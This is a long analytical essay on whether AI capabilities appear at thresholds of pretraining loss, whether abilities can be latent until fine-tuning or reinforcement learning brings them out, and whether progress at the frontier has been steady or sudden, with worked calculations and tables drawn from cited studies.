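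None of these numbers shows which tasks a model can do. Imagine 100 tokens of code in which 95 are routine and five are the crucial steps. At a loss of 0.91, a model gives each routine token a probability of 45% and each crucial one 4%. It could then reach 0.76 in two quite different ways:

- It could improve only on the routine tokens, to 53% each. Its chance of getting all five crucial steps right would stay at one in 10 million.
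- It could improve only on the crucial tokens, to 80% each. Its chance of getting all five right would rise to one in three.

Both versions make the passage 3.3 million times more probable, but only one can do the task. Du's models with the same loss performed alike because they had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture, and so presumably improved on the same kinds of token. A developer that changes its data or methods between models can't assume that models with the same loss will perform alike.

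Loss can also fall without changing a model's answers. As in the multiple-choice tests, a model can give the correct token more probability and still rank a wrong one higher. Consistent with this, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' response that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

The forecast window also includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where perplexity is exactly 2 and the average probability is one half. There is no known reason to expect anything special there. The same model would have a different perplexity if OpenAI split the code into longer or shorter tokens.

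### Levels identified after the fact

Pachocki matched abilities to levels of loss after OpenAI had seen the abilities. He acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at those levels. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of loss. If loss falls with almost every new generation of models, any new ability will first appear at some level of loss, so finding that level afterwards does not show that the ability depended on it.

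OpenAI's series also contains only a few base models, so it has the same weakness as the model families that Wei and colleagues compared. The gaps between models are too wide to show whether an ability appeared abruptly. Du's team saved dozens of copies during training, so they could see what happened within such gaps.

The mathematics result is stronger evidence than a list of benchmark scores in one respect, because OpenAI was already posing open problems before the 0.76 model existed. But everyone who has tried these problems has failed, so a model could improve from school level to nearly research level without solving any. OpenAI also had more than a year's worth of problems waiting, so the first model able to solve some of them would produce a burst of solutions even if mathematical ability had been improving steadily.

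To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to know how close earlier models came. Partial proofs and success rates over thousands of attempts could show whether the model at 0.76 broke from the trend. The newsletter writer thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened, but points out it does not show that lower perplexity caused the jump.

### Progress without much change in loss

The clearest evidence that loss does not fully explain a model's abilities comes from the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On thezvi's reading of the graph, the two base models differed little, though they came almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was a partial exception because it was larger, but he notes that it scored similarly to the much later GPT-5.5.

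The flat stretch had a practical reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. The article also describes GPT-4.5 as widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If he was right, OpenAI had invested heavily in pretraining and still trailed a competitor at a skill customers wanted.

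Pachocki's theory can accommodate these years. He thinks GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning, and that post-training developed this ability to produce modern reasoning models. So reaching a certain loss would be necessary for an ability but not sufficient. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can credit falling loss when an ability appears as loss falls, and say the ability was already there when it appears while loss is flat. To test the theory, they would need a way to detect the hidden ability before post-training.

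Loss fell again from GPT-5.3 onwards, and thezvi calls the improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a huge leap. But the software developer Simon Willison writes that GPT-6.2 has had a mixed reception and that its Astra version scores a little below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, since Fable's base model might have an even lower loss. Anthropic has not published that model's loss.

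Even when loss and ability improve together, a third factor may be responsible. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "years of research and big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. GPT-4 and Astra therefore differ in several ways at once.

### The tokenizer, the code and the floor

The flat stretch could be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, which usually means it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. If a new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens, a model equal to GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91.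 Without a correction, real progress of about that size would not show on the graph.

Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests comparing developers by *bits per byte*, which divides a model's total prediction error by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens:

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Here b is the average number of bytes in a token. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another averages three, a loss of 0.819 with the first is equivalent to 0.614 with the second, because both equal 0.295 bits per byte. That difference of about 0.2 is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the forecast window.

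Researchers using bits per byte would still have to choose which text to test on. OpenAI's internal code suits a company that relies on AI to write software, but Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model can also get better at code because its developers trained it on more code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) argues against relying on one undivided body of text and measures models on 546 domains. If Pachocki's levels reflect general ability, abilities should also appear at particular levels of loss on text that isn't code.

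The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small sample matters more when measuring a window only 0.02 wide than when measuring the whole fall since GPT-3.5. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and tokens were independent, OpenAI would need about 350,000 tokens to measure the average loss to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. Real code is repetitive, so its tokens are not independent and OpenAI would need more. Testing every model on the same code reduces the error in comparisons between models, but the exact position of a threshold remains uncertain.

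The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how big a step the window represents. Suppose a model's avoidable loss, the part above the floor, falls by 10% each time compute doubles. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts avoidable loss from 0.26 to 0.20 and takes about six times the starting compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same step cuts avoidable loss from 0.11 to 0.05 and takes nearly 180 times the starting compute. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. If he is right, an ability could improve steadily with compute but seem to jump when plotted against loss.

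### Microsoft's comparison

Microsoft's response gives outsiders one direct comparison between developers. Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He placed the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers are comparable because they come from the same data and MAI-2 has the same tokenizer.

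Comparing MAI-2 with GPT-5.6 Sol helps separate the effect of loss from the effects of at least some of what OpenAI did to achieve it. If loss largely determines a model's abilities, the two models should perform similarly after equivalent post-training, even on tasks other than coding. If they perform very differently, the training data or some other part of the method matters too. One similar loss figure is not enough to settle this, and comparing the two companies' finished products would be a poor test because their post-training differs.

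Other responses supported publishing the figures without accepting that particular abilities have particular thresholds. Tenobrus, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity, preferred measuring perplexity to measuring compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss would reflect that improvement even though a count of operations would not. This is a good reason to track loss even if every ability improves smoothly.

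### Making 0.68–0.7 a fair test

OpenAI's forecast for the next range of prediction error is more useful than its account of earlier levels because OpenAI gave the numbers in advance. But it didn't specify which abilities would appear. If any impressive result from a model in that range counts as a success, the forecast is almost certain to come true.

A fairer version would begin with a list of tasks fixed before anyone tests a model in the window. OpenAI would test its current models on these tasks enough times to detect very low success rates, publish those rates, and say what result would count as evidence against a threshold. It would also keep the evaluation text and tokenizer the same, publish the margin of error, and report loss on several kinds of text.

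It would then need results at several loss values. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 solves 2% of the tasks and one with a loss of 0.68 solves 30%. If the odds of success grow by the same factor with each 0.02 fall in loss, models at 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70 should solve about 4%, 9% and 17%. If there is a threshold between 0.70 and 0.68, the score should stay near 2% down to 0.70 and then rise steeply. The results at 0.76 and 0.68 would be the same in both cases.

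OpenAI could get the intermediate points by saving copies during one pretraining run, as Du's team did, and giving every copy the same post-training, tools and reasoning time. To test whether loss itself matters, it would also need a second model that reaches the same losses differently, such as a smaller model trained on more data. If both models improve at the same loss, that would be good evidence for Pachocki's claim; otherwise, the level is specific to one way of training.

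Ideally, another developer would repeat the test, and Microsoft already has the evaluation data and a compatible tokenizer. Anthropic may have to wait even to publish its loss figures, since thezvi says the restrictions following its stock market listing last until 14 December. OpenAI may not have long to set out its predictions, since he also notes that OpenAI's next internal model is already a further step beyond GPT-6.2.

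## Can a model have an ability before anyone can use it?

Pachocki describes a latent ability when he says that GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning before post-training developed it. If such abilities are common, a model can improve for years without its users noticing and then seem to improve all at once.

Suppose a task needs a particular method. A model's success rate is then the chance that it tries the method (access) multiplied by the chance that the method works when it does (competence):

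success = access × competence

Over several generations of a hypothetical base model, the share of attempts at a method that succeed rises steadily from 10% to 60%. An ordinary prompt gets the model to try the method only 2% of the time, so its overall success rate rises only from 0.2% to 1.2%. The developer then fine-tunes the newest model to try the method 90% of the time, and overall success jumps to 54%. The same fine-tuning would have raised the oldest model's success rate only to 9%. Fine-tuning causes the jump by getting the model to use the method more often, but the size of the jump depends on how much the model's competence had already grown.

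### Pictures a model could draw but not on request

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found a gap of this kind in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. To draw one, a model has to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

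At first the models drew something closer to one of the familiar kinds. The researchers then tried two other ways of getting the right picture from copies saved during training. One was to edit the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting the components that stand for properties such as blue. The other was "overprompting", or asking for a more intense colour than usual. Both methods worked in all five training runs from about 6,000 steps. Ordinary prompts didn't work until about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others.

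The same methods failed on earlier copies of the model, so the model must have learned something in between, and the researchers had not supplied the ability themselves by pushing it towards blue. Park's team also took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about the time the other methods began to work, and later ones, could then draw small blue circles. The later training seems mainly to have connected the request to an ability the model already had.

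The gap can last much longer. In a test on photographs of celebrities, internal edits could make the model produce pictures of a woman in a hat from around training step 500,000, but ordinary prompts for such pictures still failed after 2 million steps.

Park and colleagues give good evidence that an ability can be present but unused. They report that the hidden ability appeared suddenly, in contrast to grokking, where the internal mechanism builds up gradually. Their score may exaggerate the suddenness because it counts the pictures a classifier accepts, and a gradual shift from purple to blue could cross the classifier's boundary quickly. Most of the models also had only two or three properties to combine, far fewer than a language model does.

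### Fine-tuning as an early indicator

Fine-tuning can reveal an approaching ability in language models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Like Du's team, they plotted scores against pretraining loss L, and they described each curve with the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

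B is roughly the level of guessing, E is the point of emergence, and A sets how steeply scores rise after it. Fine-tuning on a task moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. The team fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

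They made their predictions from copies of the smallest model, almost all of which did no better than guessing when prompted normally. On all four tests, they predicted the loss at which the ability would emerge to within 0.1. The team then withheld the more advanced copies to see how early the method would still work. The last column of the table converts how far ahead the method worked into time for a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year.

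| Test | Extra compute before emergence | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (acceptable grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A lab that multiplies its compute by ten in one step, as SSI plans to, would overshoot this range on every test. It could still use the method by saving copies of the model during the larger training run.

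Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of its problems. Snell and colleagues estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model that large to test the estimate.

These experiments don't show whether the model already had the ability. Fine-tuning might bring out something the model had learned, or it might teach the task sooner than pretraining would have. The team doesn't choose between these explanations. A forecaster can use the method either way, but someone claiming that a model has a latent ability needs to know which explanation is right.

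### What many attempts reveal

Researchers who study reinforcement learning have disagreed about the same question. The debate concerns training in which a program checks the model's final answers to math or programming problems. Reinforcing the successful attempts could teach the model something new, or it could make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

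pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, because 1 − 0.98^100 is 0.87. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

Training can greatly improve a model's success rate on a single attempt and still leave it solving fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model has a 2% chance of solving each. Reinforcement learning raises the chance on the first to 90% but lowers the chance on the second to zero. The trained model then averages 45% on one attempt, compared with the base model's 2%. If each model gets 100 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 87%.

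Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. As the team trained a model with reinforcement learning, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. A program rarely passes a full set of automatic checks by luck. For mathematics, the researchers read each model's solutions to school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

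Some later results are similar. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by an average of only 0.5 points across five models.

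A high pass@k shows that the base model can produce correct solutions, but not that users can pick them out. A programmer with an automatic checker can discard 99 bad programs and keep the good one, but someone who needs business advice has no such checker, so for them a rise in the success rate from 2% to 90% is nearly as good as a new ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that, as k grows without limit, pass@k only counts the problems a model has any chance of solving, and proposes a measure that also shows how reliably the model solves them.

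### A few decisive words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a solution training makes a difference. The researchers ran a base model with 4 billion parameters alongside its trained version on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the researchers inserted the trained model's token, and the base model wrote everything else.

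| Method | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at points of disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The insertions made up about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Inserting just the trained model's usual opening word recovered 35%. The combined method also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

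The base model could therefore write most of a successful solution, which favours the easier-access view. But each inserted token affects everything the model writes after it, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Much of the skill in solving a hard problem may lie in a few good decisions, which the trained model supplied. Zhang and colleagues show where the improvement occurs, but not whether it is a new ability.

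### Problems the base model never solved

The main evidence on the other side is problems that a base model fails even after a very large number of attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can make some of these problems solvable. Yue's team had left open whether a model trained for longer or at a larger scale would overtake its base model.

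In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial setting in which they knew everything the model had seen. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. For example, with the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", it could reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During pretraining, it saw only single steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter, with no guidance on how to get there.

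The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, and the model reused them on new problems.

No successes in 1,024 attempts does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The researchers also made problems hard by limiting output to 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step solution, so the base model may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. In the mathematics tests of *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a larger token limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points.

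The shortcuts are better evidence than the zero, because Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules and knew that pretraining had contained no shortcuts. They found something similar when they taught Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. The version before reinforcement learning rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts at each. The final model also correctly used one shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although its training had never demonstrated or required that shortcut.

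Another of their experiments compared models that had seen about the same proportion of reducing steps in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced many more shortcuts in the model whose data more often had these steps following one another in chains. So the way pretraining organises basic skills can affect what a model is able to learn afterwards, even if none of its data shows the final ability.

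### From almost never to never

The two sides' results are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small models both operations separately until they made almost no mistakes, then tested them on problems requiring two to four operations in a row. Some copies also received 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. The table shows accuracy on one attempt, before and after identical reinforcement learning.

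| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models could do each part perfectly, but they learned nothing until they sometimes produced a complete solution. Gemma could already solve some problems before reinforcement learning began, but so rarely that a test could easily miss it. Although it had failed all 64 attempts at each test problem, Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough to start it improving.

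Cai's team explains that complete failure is a serious obstacle because a common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens whatever the better ones did. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With eight attempts per problem and a success rate of 0.01%, the model succeeds at least once on fewer than one problem in 1,000. At a success rate of 2%, it does so on about 15% of problems. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a related mathematical result, that if a base model is barely better than random guessing on a problem, improving it may take exponentially many training steps.

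Slow progress in a base model could plausibly produce a sudden gain in the finished product through a threshold effect. A base model whose success rate on a task improves from 0.01% to 2% still looks useless to an ordinary user. But the same reinforcement learning that failed on the earlier version may now raise that rate to 50% or more.

Gains can also look sudden during reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a long plateau followed by an abrupt jump in several models and tasks, and interprets this as the discovery of new strategies. A self-reinforcing process could produce the same shape. If a success rate of one in 100,000 doubles every 100 steps, it takes 1,000 steps to reach about 1% and only another 600 to reach about 66%. The plateau and jump are therefore weak evidence of discovery unless researchers also measure the very low success rates during the plateau.

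Developers can help a model past this obstacle by giving it more information. Cai and colleagues added worked solutions from a stronger model to 20 problems in each of three rounds, and pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded correct intermediate steps and raised a behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, where rewarding only the final answer had failed. Because both methods give the model extra guidance, they are poor tests of whether the ability was already latent.

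Even with good preparation, reinforcement learning has limits. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it produced the largest gains, over 22 points when the model was allowed 128 attempts, if pretraining had included some difficult material but not enough for mastery. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that also required a skill the model had not learned.

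The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved partway through pretraining. When applied directly to these copies, it improved both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved in 32 attempts. When applied after fine-tuning on worked solutions, it mainly made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Yue's crossover therefore occurs with some training methods and is not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

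### Gains from prompts, tools and time

Using a model better can improve its performance as much as a large increase in training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the techniques available at the time, including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the increase in training compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

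A fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth for a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, and a twentyfold gain equals about 26 months. Davidson and colleagues compiled these estimates from published results on different tasks, so the gains don't necessarily add up when a developer combines techniques. The estimates also describe models from 2023. In more recent results, a single opening word produced 35% of a training gain and a larger token limit added more than 50 points, but these figures come from small models or particular tests and have no equivalent in compute. They show that results from an ordinary prompt can still fall far below what a model can do.

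Not all of these gains come from abilities the model already had. A model that solves a problem when it has more time to think probably had the necessary skills already, but one that looks up the answer with a search tool has gained access to knowledge it lacked.

### Making a latent ability testable

A developer that puts depth first could improve a base model slowly for years, add a few weeks of post-training and a good set of tools, and then release many useful features at once. The developer would be right that the earlier work made this jump in usefulness possible, but the jump would not show that the base model had crossed a threshold.

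The developer must also be able to show the ability before the release, since otherwise no result could count against its claim that the ability was latent. Allowing more attempts isn't enough because, as Yue's team acknowledges, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. To make a useful claim, the developer has to name the task, the elicitation method, the number of attempts, and the thinking time allowed.

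The developer could then apply the same elicitation methods to copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. If scores rise steadily across the copies while ordinary prompts don't reveal the ability, the ability grew gradually and only access to it changed at release. If several methods begin to work at the same point in training, as in Park's experiments, the ability probably appeared then. Fine-tuning needs an extra control because it can teach the model a new ability. If a very early copy does just as well after the same fine-tuning, the ability came from the fine-tuning, not the later model's depth.

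## Has progress at the frontier been steady, or has it jumped?

If thresholds and latent abilities often produced large gains, the record of the best public models should contain periods of little progress followed by jumps. The size of a jump depends on what people had reason to expect at the time. The research group AI Impacts developed a way to measure jumps against such expectations while studying older technologies.

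### Counting a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, a *discontinuity* is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. The researchers measured it by how many years early the progress arrived. If a trend had been rising by r units a year, stood at y₀ when last measured, and reaches y₁ after t more years, the size of the discontinuity is

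D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − t

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology has reached 600 units and is gaining two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls one *robust* if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

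The formula subtracts the waiting time, which matters for secretive laboratories. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once is not a discontinuity. Similarly, if a developer published nothing for three years and then released a model exactly on its old trend, the release would startle the public, but D would be zero.

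AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had a large, robust one. On average, about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

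Two of the case studies were about AI. Neither the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 nor AlexNet's error rate in 2012 showed a ten-year discontinuity, though the competition had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's. AlexNet still transformed its field, so a result can evidently do that without being a discontinuity of this size.

Whether progress looks steady or sudden can depend on the measure and on the curve used to represent the past trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises.

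AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff is of little use for language models because they improve too fast, so months are a better unit. At the current rate, ten years of progress on the broadest index of AI ability would be about 140 points, which is more than the gap between the lowest and highest models on that index (54 and 162). AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero, as it explains in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. With no earlier progress to divide by, any gain would be infinitely many years early. The number of unsolved mathematics problems that a developer's models have solved starts at zero, so the first solution has no meaningful size on this scale.

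### How a benchmark fills up

A steady rise in ability can still produce a steep rise on a single benchmark. Researchers often assume that a model's chance of answering a question follows a *logistic curve*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, p is also the expected score. In the table, x rises in equal steps.

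| Ability relative to difficulty (x) | Score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Each step improves ability by the same amount, but the middle steps add three times as many points as those at the ends. Scores rise more gradually on a benchmark whose questions vary more in difficulty, because the model can answer the easy ones long before the hard ones.

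FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had one of the steepest recent rises. On Tier 4, its hardest level, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. On the logistic curve, x goes from −2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months, or a little under half a unit a month. If ability had risen at exactly that rate, the scores would have looked like this:

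| Months after July 2025 | Score with steady progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

About two thirds of the total gain would come between the third and ninth months. Someone who checked the benchmark only at those two points would see the score rise from 18% to 79% and could easily conclude that mathematical ability had jumped.

This calculation assumes steady progress rather than using the real scores from those months, and a sudden leap would give the same two endpoints. The endpoints are also rough. Epoch revised the problem set from 50 problems to 43 in between, so the two scores come from different tests. If a fifth of the original problems had been faulty, no model could have scored above 80% on that set, and 5% would have understated what early models could do. Near the top, one more failure among the 43 problems would lower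 x by about 0.7, or six weeks of progress at the steady rate.

### The index that covers most benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, since models always score mid-range on some of them while scoring at the bottom or top of others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many tests on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its latest analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Records by reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. Records by non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

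The two lines overlap in time. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

AI Impacts' formula gives a larger figure because it uses only the records that existed at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 when the record was 130.0, and records had been rising by 3 points a year since GPT-4, so o1-mini arrived about two years early. Given Epoch's margin of error for o1-mini, it could have been anywhere from nine months to nearly two and a half years early. By either method, reasoning models brought a jump in level, though a small one compared with the historical cases.

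Since then, the record has followed its trend line closely. The model furthest ahead was o1, by about six weeks, and the one furthest behind was GPT-5 Pro, by about eight. The fit is close partly because Epoch fitted the line to these same models. The uncertainty in each score is also larger than most of the gaps. Still, even a six-month leap would stand out, because it would be worth seven points. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but its record-setting models from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.5 Pro stayed within two points of the line.

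The latest record in Epoch's data is Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, set in June 2026. By the end of August, no released model had beaten it, and the trend line had reached 165. A new model exactly on the line would then have beaten the record by 2.5 points, which might have looked like a breakthrough but would only have made up for nearly three months without a new record.

OpenAI used its own version of the index to calculate a slightly faster rate than Epoch's, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. Over one year, the difference adds up to about two months of progress.

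Models can gain a constant number of points a year without becoming more useful at a constant rate. The choice of two reference models sets the size of a point, regardless of how much a point helps a user. A three-point gain might make little difference to most work and still make a model good enough to save time on one kind of task.

### A steeper line or a higher one

Reasoning models brought both a jump in the level of frontier progress and a change in its slope, which are easy to confuse. A jump raises the trend by a fixed amount, while a change in slope has an effect that starts at zero and grows over time. The table compares the two for a hypothetical index that stands at 130 and has been gaining 6 points a year.

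| Time after the change | Old trend | Jump of 5 points, same slope | No jump, slope of 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 135 | 130 |
| 6 months | 133 | 138 | 137 |
| 12 months | 136 | 141 | 144 |
| 24 months | 142 | 147 | 158 |

After seven and a half months, both versions stand at 138.75, so an observer could not tell which had happened from one new model released at that point, but could from several. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts researchers kept the old trend as their best guess after one surprising point and began a new, faster trend only at the third.

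Progress in superconductors has both jumped and sped up. In 1987, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and the record's rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year. After the printing press was invented, book production saw a lasting increase in its growth rate, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

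Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fits each curve to early models, checks the predictions for later ones, then adds another model and repeats the process. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The data therefore support an acceleration more firmly than a break at one moment.

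The fourth measure did not accelerate. It came from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks, but there was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

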